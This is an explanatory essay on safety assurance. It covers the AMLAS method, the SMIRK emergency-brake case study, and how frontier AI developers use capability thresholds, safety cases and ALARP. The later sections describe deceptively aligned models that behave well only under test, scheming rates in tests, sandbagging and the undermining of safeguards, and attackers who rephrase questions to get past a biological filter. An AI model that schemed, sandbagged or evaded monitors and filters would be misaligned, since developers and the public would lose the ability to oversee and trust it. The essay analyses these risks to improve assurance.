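Limits on speed, weather and place reduce how often a self-driving shuttle meets something it can't handle. Inside those limits, its camera software still has to recognise pedestrians. Developers train that software on examples because nobody knows how to write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for arguing that a component built this way is safe enough. A Swedish team then applied it to an emergency brake and published the component's whole safety case, including the test results.

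### Why older software assurance does not fit

The railway and aviation standards rely on checking code against written requirements. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning typically replaces the detailed specification with a set of representative data. The older methods have no steps for the decisions that then matter most, such as which images to collect and how to label them.

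An inspector also cannot trace a requirement into the finished model, a limit already noted in the defence standard. The pedestrian detector in the Swedish brake has about 7.5 million parameters in 191 layers, and nobody can identify which of them recognise children. The Swedish team instead traced its safety requirements to requirements on the data, for example that the images include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

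Errors also cluster. In the York team's worked example, a detector must recognise a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. A car sees each sign in many frames, so a few scattered misses would do no harm, but a model that fails on a sign half hidden by a branch may go on failing in frame after frame. If engineers measure the 95% across all frames, a detector that completely misses five signs in every 100 and always sees the others would pass, and the car could drive through those five.

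### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development and requires 34 items of evidence and argument. Each stage has a template argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence.

| Stage | Main evidence | What the team argues from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment |
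| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets, checked by expert review or simulation | The targets capture those safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, checks on each | The data are good enough to train and test the model |
| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions, internal test results | The model is of a suitable type and the team built it suitably |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests, and mathematical proofs where feasible | The model meets the targets on data it has not met before |
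| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration tests, monitoring plans | The model still meets the requirements inside the real system |

In the first stage, the team decides what the component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe. This depends partly on the vehicle's other equipment. For example, if a stored map also marked the stop signs, the team could set a lower requirement for the camera.

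The second stage turns this into numbers. The York team suggests asking how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, and how many a car passes over that distance. The frame rate and the stopping distance then determine how many frames the detector must get right. Besides the 95% target, the example requires false detections in fewer than 1% of frames and positions accurate to 1.2 metres. The team combines these into one score and requires the detector to achieve it in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or half hidden.

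The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't use. It also adds synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. Completeness is the hardest property to achieve because there are so many combinations of conditions to cover. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations for every type of sign. A hundred images of each would come to 172,800 per type of sign, before excluding impossible combinations.

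Training produces many candidate models, and several may meet every target. The developers then compare these models on misses and false alarms and choose one that no other candidate beats on both.

People outside the development team verify the model on images that the developers never used, with extra examples of difficult but realistic cases. They might gradually add fog until the detector fails. For some networks, software can also prove that fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer on any of the test images. The proof covers only those images, and the technique can't yet handle many of the networks that industry uses.

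A deliberately hard test set is good for finding faults, but it is not a random sample of the images a model will see in service, so the model's error rate on it is not its failure rate there.

The last stage checks that the model still works on the vehicle's computer, which may store the parameters less precisely. It also covers monitoring after release. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system that correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, and its discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

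### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe a system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. They state that it is a demonstrator and should never be used in a real vehicle. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second learned component, the anomaly filter, rejects images that look unlike the training data. The car brakes at full power if the detector finds a pedestrian, the filter accepts the image, and the object passes a simple plausibility check, for example that it isn't flying.

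The filter is there because unnecessary braking is also dangerous. The team judged that a driver could often brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but would have no chance to counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

The SMIRK team limited operation to clear daytime weather, speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian moving in a straight line. Six performance requirements covered accuracy, misses, false alarms, consecutive misses, position and processing speed. The main target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team then checked that SMIRK could meet it, which shows that the target was feasible but not that it was safe enough.

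The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each. The team trained the detector on three of the figures, all adults, and used two more for internal tests. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model led the verification, which used the remaining three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows the verification results.

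| Requirement | Target | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector needed the filter to meet the target for false positives. Borg and colleagues conclude that with the filter, the model meets every requirement. But the last target in the table is looser than the one in their original specification, which allows at most 1% of five-frame runs to have more than one miss. They tested against a limit of 3%. The result, 2.3%, meets that limit but not the original one, and they do not explain the difference.

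The detector's misses also cluster. With the filter on, it missed about 2% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered at random, about 0.4% of five-frame runs would contain two or more, but the actual figure was six times that. Sequences of misses matter more because SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the filter has rejected, so one wrong rejection at 70 metres could stop the car from braking for that pedestrian at all.

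The published tables also show that the filter raised the number of missed images by 2,762, and that 2,546 of these were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. His missed images rose from 54 to 2,600, while the businesswoman's rose from 74 to 87. Borg and colleagues discuss the detector's trouble with distant children but not this result. A filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs will sometimes reject people who look unfamiliar, which matters here because road workers spend more time than most people standing in the road.

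### Whether the filter was worth having

Within 80 metres, the filter removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, which looks like a very bad trade. About half of the original 330 false positives also didn't matter, because they were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right. The rest were mostly pyramids, one of the simple shapes the team used to represent other objects.

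However, 97% of the images in the verification data contain a pedestrian, which is nothing like a real road. Suppose images stood for encounters and only 1 in 100 objects in the car's path was a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the filter would prevent about 28 unnecessary stops and add about 0.2 missed pedestrians, or one for every 150 stops prevented. If half the objects were pedestrians, it would prevent only 1.5 unnecessary stops for each extra miss. The filter is probably a good safeguard in the first case and a bad one in the second. Nobody can tell from the test data which case applies, because the team chose the mix of images.

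The system tests are more reassuring, though there were few of them. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 25 slightly altered copies, and the car began to brake in all 50. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25, when the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. These counted as passes because the test was whether the car braked. Even if the 50 scenarios were a fair sample of real encounters, they would support only a claim that the system fails to brake in less than about 6% of encounters.

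The argument had many other gaps. The simulated scenery barely varied apart from the clouds, so the detector had seen hardly any bushes, animals or road signs that might resemble a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team did not systematically analyse how the argument would carry over to a real car, and left out deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues had found in earlier work that similar tests could give considerably different results in different simulators.

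### When to stop improving a model

Under AMLAS, a team returns to an earlier stage when its model fails a requirement. The journal version gives no cost test for a team whose model passes. British law has such a test, so an assessor who treated SMIRK as a real product would ask, as HSE does, what more the developers could do and why they have not done it.

The team had plausible ways to reduce the risk further. It could have trained on a construction worker with little extra work, because scripts generated all the images, though it would then have needed another unfamiliar figure for verification. It could also have tried a larger detector. It had chosen a small one to balance accuracy against speed, but the slowest image took 52 milliseconds and the requirement allowed 100, though a computer in a car might be slower. Each option would have been worth a few days' work before anyone argued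 about gross disproportion.

The comparison is harder when the improvement is simply more data. Suppose a fleet's emergency brakes will meet 200 pedestrians over ten years who will die unless the brake works, and that the brake misses 2% of them. Each doubling of the training data cuts the misses by a fifth and costs twice as much as the last. (These figures are invented, and each death prevented is worth £2m.)

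| Doubling | Cost | Deaths prevented | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1m | 0.80 | £1.6m | 0.6 |
| Second | £2m | 0.64 | £1.28m | 1.6 |
| Third | £4m | 0.51 | £1.02m | 3.9 |
| Fourth | £8m | 0.41 | £0.82m | 9.8 |
| Fifth | £16m | 0.33 | £0.66m | 24 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must continue through the fourth doubling, while an ordinary cost-benefit test would stop after the first. A learned component has an advantage over conventional software here, because its developer can train the same model on a quarter of its data, then half, then all of it, and see how quickly the misses fall. At Sizewell B, nobody could calculate how much safer an extra check made the plant.

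That curve describes only the kinds of pedestrian in the test data. Doubling the data on office workers might not improve performance on road workers, so the developer should also ask whether a small amount of different data would help more than a large amount of the same.

### Deciding what performance to require

Someone has to set a minimum standard, often without knowing what a model can achieve, before anyone can ask whether further improvement is worth its cost. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) call acceptable risk targets "a fundamental input" that should come from experts in the field or from regulators. They suggest basing the targets on an existing system, on standards, or on the views of people who know the setting. For cancer screening, the targets would take account of how well human specialists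 do and how closely they check the machine.

As with the careful and competent driver standard, a developer can meet a human benchmark and still leave a risk that would be easy to reduce. If no model can meet the benchmark, the benchmark correctly keeps the component out of use, but nobody finds this out until someone has tried to build a model that meets it.

Two other approaches treat the minimum and further improvement separately. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) starts from a numerical target for the whole system and uses fault trees to work out how often the learned part may fail. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a similar target, such as the vehicle causing less harm than human drivers, with ALARP as a complementary criterion.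 This matches HSE's scheme, but the developer needs a credible failure rate for the component, which test accuracy alone can't provide.

The templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, also include ALARP explicitly (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). Part of their argument that a learned component's requirements are valid is showing that the remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP, after considering all the available design measures and their cost, effort and benefit. The templates are meant to support the developer's own reasoning, so the developer still has to weigh the measures.

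A working group (SASWG) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, openly leaves much to the developer in its objectives for autonomous systems. The objectives occasionally use words like "appropriate" and "suitable" so that they can apply to any industry, and users are expected "to describe, and justify, how these terms have been interpreted" (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022). The abstract of SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps that wording. One objective in the 2022 version, "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", requires a written definition but doesn't set how strict it must be.

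"Reasonably practicable" is vague too, but unlike "appropriate" it is backed by the test of gross disproportion. A developer could justify 93% as appropriate because an earlier project used it, which is roughly how SMIRK got its figure. ALARP would also require the developer to explain why it did not aim for 95%. The Club's approach would be stronger if users had to justify each "appropriate" by naming the next better option and its cost.

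### Drift, bias and proof that the method works

A model's surroundings change after testing, for example when road workers get new uniforms or a town buys e-scooters. AMLAS relies on monitoring to catch such changes. Paterson and colleagues cite work by Denney and Pai that pairs warning indicators with ways to recover, for uncrewed aircraft that taxi with the help of neural networks. Good monitoring is difficult, as SMIRK's filter shows. When the filter examined the whole image, it showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog but couldn't pick out a strange object. When it examined only the area around the object, it could reject shapes, but not reliably within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among the method's open questions.

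Confirmation bias is a danger in any safety case, since the people who write it usually want the system to go into service. Bloomfield and colleagues ask authors to write down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or weakly supported, and answer each one. They also suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. AMLAS calls for independent verifiers with an adversarial mindset.

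The SMIRK team did some of this by having independent engineers test the model and by holding formal inspections of its requirements. But the inspectors came from the organisations that wrote the paper, and three of the authors decided in an online meeting that two of the requirements-based tests had passed. The change from 1% to 3% remained after these checks and peer review. An outsider whose only task was to look for defeaters would have had a good chance of finding it, since both figures are in the same document.

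Borg and colleagues also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. This was a sensible compromise for a research project, but ALARP depends on an identifiable duty holder, which a template cannot supply.

It is not yet known whether AMLAS makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues say published studies show some evidence that it can be applied in various sectors. In one study, of a system that recommends sepsis treatment, clinicians, developers and safety engineers found the first two stages hardest because the condition is so uncertain. In another, York researchers used the whole method on a wildfire alert system, where the two hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These studies are evidence that teams can follow the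 stages and that doing so makes them discuss hazards early. To measure the method's effect on safety, a study would have to compare similar components built with and without it and count the dangerous faults that independent testers found in each.

The York team also notes that AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its companion guidance, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system. Both were developed with autonomous systems in mind, and Paterson and colleagues state that their method is mainly for traditional learned components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

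## Safety cases and capability thresholds for frontier AI models

A pedestrian detector has one task, so its developers can set a limit on how often it may miss someone. A frontier AI model answers questions on any subject, writes code and operates other software, and nobody can list everything people will do with it. Its developers therefore ask whether the model could help cause a disaster and, if so, whether its safeguards are strong enough, and they answer mostly in words rather than numbers. In March 2026, three researchers at the University of York argued that these answers ignore much of what makes a safety case useful, including ALARP.

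### Capability thresholds

The largest developers publish policies built on capability thresholds. Each company states in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without more protection. If a model reaches a threshold, the company promises to add safeguards, or to hold the model back if they aren't good enough. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the capability level is a proxy for risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

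*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it calls for them during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

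OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. It put sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly in tests) and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the criteria. ALARP, by contrast, covers reasonably foreseeable hazards whether or not anyone can measure them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, contains a typical threshold decision. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which concerns making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Its tests found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards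 it already used on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

In July, Anthropic argued in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Railway companies would call this argument a comparison with a reference system, and it has the same weakness, because it depends on the earlier verdict about the reference. The comparison may have been fair, but by September Anthropic had raised its general rating from "very low" to "low".

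Pistillo also reports that researchers disagree about what OpenAI's earlier phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" covers, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same model. Developers can change their thresholds, too. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic changed the test for novel weapons from whether a model significantly helps threat actors to whether it substitutes for scarce human experts. In his post *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a strictly harder threshold to cross, and objects that Anthropic described the change in a system card as a clarification.

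A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns which skills matter. But the Ministry of Defence warns its project teams against changing their criteria in response to a failed test, and an outsider can't easily tell which of the two has happened. The company could remove the doubt by publishing its verdict under both the old and the new wording.

Test scores can't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold if nobody has decided what score counts. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after asking teams of experts to work on biological problems with it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi), Mowshowitz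 calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He agrees with the decision but asks what number would have reversed it.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it can attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. The estimate was for a slightly different internal model, but he thinks it is close enough that nobody can confidently say the company is below the threshold. A numerical threshold still needs a rule for estimates whose range includes it.

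### Ratings in words

Anthropic also publishes a longer argument about its models as a group, the *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims, most with a likelihood given in words. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models are very unlikely to have harmful aims that show up everywhere and that the company has missed.

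Four kinds of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes that Anthropic designed to cause trouble and a review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

The strength of the conclusion depends on how independent the strands are. Suppose a reader who began at even odds and saw only one strand would take "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. If the strands are independent, together they bring the chance down to about 2%, which fits "very unlikely". If they all depend on one assumption, they add little to each other and the chance stays near 20%. Anthropic names a possible shared assumption in its list of limitations, where it accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves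 well only when it detects a test would weaken several strands at once, just as a shared fault can disable two protection channels.

The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) rated alignment risk "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models", so the label stayed the same even though the risk rose. Risk matrices lose information in the same way.

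When Anthropic did change the label, from "very low" to "low", it cited greater uncertainty after its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. A reader can't tell from the label whether the company thinks its models have become more dangerous or its earlier estimate deserved less trust. The difference matters because a developer reduces danger by changing the model or its safeguards, and reduces uncertainty by gathering evidence.

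In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic aimed higher, for a clear and checkable argument that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Describing the risk in words may be more honest for now, since a precise figure could be as meaningless as the 10⁻³¹ that some analysts enter for software. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could keep the verbal descriptions and attach a rough numerical range to each, so that readers could check whether the claims add up.

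### Safety cases for release and for training

Two papers brought the safety case to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls are strong enough to stop it, it is trustworthy despite being able to, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

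Buhl and colleagues call a system "safe enough" if it "does not pose unacceptable risk". In HSE's scheme, meeting that standard shows only that the risk is outside the intolerable region. The company would still have to ask what more it could reasonably do to reduce the risk.

OpenAI has since applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation covering training, containment and monitoring should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and limits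 on how often a model may recognise a test before the company blocks it.

The review process is more demanding than the label "documentation" suggests. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes it step by step:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
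- The training team has to respond to it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment later.

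OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This resembles the independent confidence building that British nuclear regulators expect. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz also considers the access narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

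The dissent report will be worth little if the people writing it are afraid to dissent. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle that dispute.

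### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept that safety cases suit frontier AI but object to how AI researchers have built them. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly write a safety case at the end, to explain why tests of a finished model found nothing alarming. In high-hazard industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because the test flights didn't crash.

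Safety cases can also leave out part of the argument. One published template, by Goemans and colleagues, goes directly from the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attack to the evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

The York team wants developers to reduce risk in order. They should remove a hazard if they can, then make it less likely or less severe, and then record what remains for a named owner to accept. Their example is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

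1. The ability comes from the training data, which the team considers too large to clean completely.
2. Developers train the model on human feedback, which teaches it to refuse but does so imperfectly.
3. They add "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner accepts a side effect, that human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

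The example puts the steps in a sound order but moves too quickly past the first. A developer that can't remove all the dangerous text may still need to remove some of it, and the paper mentions research on filtering training data. An ALARP assessor would want to know what filtering costs, how much useful biology the model would lose, and how much dangerous ability would remain, before moving on to training that only discourages the model from using that ability.

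The York team's other example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching but has different aims. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A large reduction doesn't establish that the remaining risk is ALARP. If a company's agents faced situations like those in the tests 1,000 times a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten cases of scheming daily. Tests are also least reliable for this hazard, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well in them.

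Feakins and colleagues discuss ALARP in one short paragraph. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would appear infinite, and no risk assessment could be made to work. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because the risk owner may proceed once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

The "as low as reasonably practicable" test requires developers to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the harm from a frontier AI model is treated as infinite, so is the benefit of anything that makes it less likely, and no finite cost can be disproportionate. The test therefore needs a finite value for the harm. At £2m a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16,000 trillion, so a measure that cut the probability by one in a billion would be worth £16m. Nobody can estimate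 a probability that finely, so for the worst outcomes developers would need to set a limit on tolerable risk and agree what evidence would show that they were within it.

### Replies and deeper doubts

Defenders of the earlier work can point out that it did consider development. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could also guide decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but say that neither paper develops the point.

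OpenAI's recent practice is a better answer, because a document that managers must approve before a training run continues can change how the company trains the model, as the York team wants. It doesn't fully meet their objection, because the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues dislike dividing a system's life into separate cases. The division seems workable if each case records the assumptions that the next one inherits. On the Cambrian railway line, nobody carried a supplier's design change from one project's safety argument to another's.

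Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and publishing reports on risk. Feakins and colleagues see a proper safety case as a way of gathering evidence about risk during development. They think Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases written to justify a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety" and have criticised for years.

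That is a fair description of the ideal, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry. British engineers had held this ideal for decades when the Nimrod Review found a safety case that had become a paper exercise. A company that has to argue that its model is safe has a reason to look for reassuring evidence, however early it starts on the argument.

A dissent report is the most direct remedy. It resembles the "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that using both would fail, and the defence guidance on software already calls for a search for counter-evidence.

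Bowen and colleagues (2025) raise a different concern, based on a 1997 defence standard, that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of the standard, since the defence ministry keeps reassessing equipment until retiring it. The concern applies more to AI companies, though, because no regulator requires them to reopen their safety cases.

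### Why a threshold is not an integrity level

Feakins and colleagues see a potential parallel between safety integrity levels and the levels that AI companies set, and suggest that industry standards for each hazard would strengthen it. The parallel is limited because a capability threshold describes the hazard, while an integrity level specifies how dependable a safeguard must be.

The equivalent of a capability threshold for the chemical vessel that needed a trip would be a statement that the vessel holds enough pressure to kill five people. The company would then know it had to act, but setting the trip's limit of 1 failure in 200 demands took a further step, comparing the tolerable rate of bursts with the rate expected without the trip.

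AI companies go from a threshold to a set of safeguards without publishing the steps in between. Anthropic's policy once came closer to publishing them, because it named levels of required safeguards separately from the thresholds that triggered them. But a list of required safeguards is still only the equivalent of telling a company to install an automatic shutdown device.

Suppose a company took the missing steps for a filter that blocks dangerous biological questions. It estimates that unfiltered help would lead to a catastrophe once in 50 years, and it tolerates one in 10,000 years. The filter may then fail against 1 in 200 of the people who seek such help, which falls in the SIL 2 band. (These figures are invented.)

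The target has to be set per person rather than per question. If the filter misses 1 dangerous question in 200 at random, someone who rephrases the question 500 times has a 92% chance of getting through. Testers would also need to try as hard as an attacker would to defeat the filter. The target would still be useful, because it would give a test team a claim to refute.

Pistillo proposes breaking each dangerous capability into smaller skills that a model must acquire first, and asking standards bodies to define those skills. Thresholds would then describe the hazard more precisely and give earlier warning, but they still would not specify how good the safeguards have to be.

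### An ALARP entry for a biological filter

The filter is a good test of whether ALARP can work here, because there is an experiment on the risk it addresses. A randomised laboratory trial from 2026 split 153 novices into those who had AI models from mid-2025 and those who did not. The models multiplied the novices' success by an estimated 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

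To turn this into an ALARP comparison, a developer needs several figures that trials do not provide. Suppose that without AI, novices have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, a loss of £20bn at £2m a life, and that an unfiltered model multiplies this chance by the factor found in the trial. Suppose also that the filter removes 80% of the added risk and costs £10m a year in computing, staff and lost business from legitimate scientists it turns away. The table gives the filter's cost divided by its benefit for this starting chance and two others.

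| Effect of the model on novices | Starting chance 1 in 1,000 | Starting chance 1 in 10,000 | Starting chance 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 2.62 times | 0.4 | 3.9 | 39 |

In the middle column, with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse the filter at 1.4 but must install it at 2.62. The verdict changes at about 1.6, well inside the interval. If this is the usual 95% interval, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above 1.6.

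Averaged over the whole interval, the cost is about 13 times the benefit, so whether ALARP requires the measure depends on the disproportion factor. HSE's usual ceiling of 10 for that factor gives little guidance for an outbreak that kills 10,000 people.

A larger trial would help, but if the true figure were 1.4, separating it from 1.6 would take about 2,750 people, 18 times as many as before. The models tested would be out of date by the time the results arrived, as those from mid-2025 already are. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons, so the old estimate may well be too low.

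The estimate may also understate the risk if the multiplier applies to a single laboratory task and an attack needs five such tasks in a row. A model that multiplies the chance of success at each task by 1.4 would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.4. In the middle column, the filter would then cost only 1.4 times its benefit. But if the novices would fail at some task however much help they had, the true effect could be zero.

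The verdict is therefore uncertain across the interval, and uncertainty about the starting chance makes it more so. Under British law the burden of proof would fall on the developer, who would have to install the filter unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A less expensive filter might also settle the question. At £2m a year, the cost in the middle column would be about three times the benefit even at 1.4.

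Once a filter exists, extending it is a separate and easier decision. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its biological filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Suppose contractors accounted for 1% of the risk, and covering them would have cost £20,000 a year. At 1.4, the benefit would be £6,400, about a third of the cost. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have had to cover contractors, even though it might have been entitled to refuse the whole filter. An assessor who considers only whether to build the filter would miss this obligation.

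### Gross disproportion and good practice

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published an argument from gross disproportion. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic state in public instead require that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk or that the risk be "low". Neither test requires the company to name the next safeguard it could have added. An ALARP argument would identify a safeguard that the company rejected and give its cost, the risk it would have removed, and the ratio between the two.

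Developers already have some of the material they need to compare a safeguard's cost with the risk it removes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic says it has temporarily widened its margin against attempts to get round the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists aggressive biological filtering among the decisions that cost the company something. The risk removed is harder to estimate, but a rough range, with reasons, would be enough for others to challenge.

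Most British companies avoid calculating whether a safety measure's cost is justified by the risk it reduces. They instead follow good practice recognised by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A frontier developer's own policy can't count as recognised good practice, because the company could comply by rewriting it. A practice agreed among developers isn't enough either unless a regulator recognises it.

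OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes account of Californian and European law and of ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A management standard can require a company to have a process for testing its filter, but it doesn't specify how well the filter must perform.

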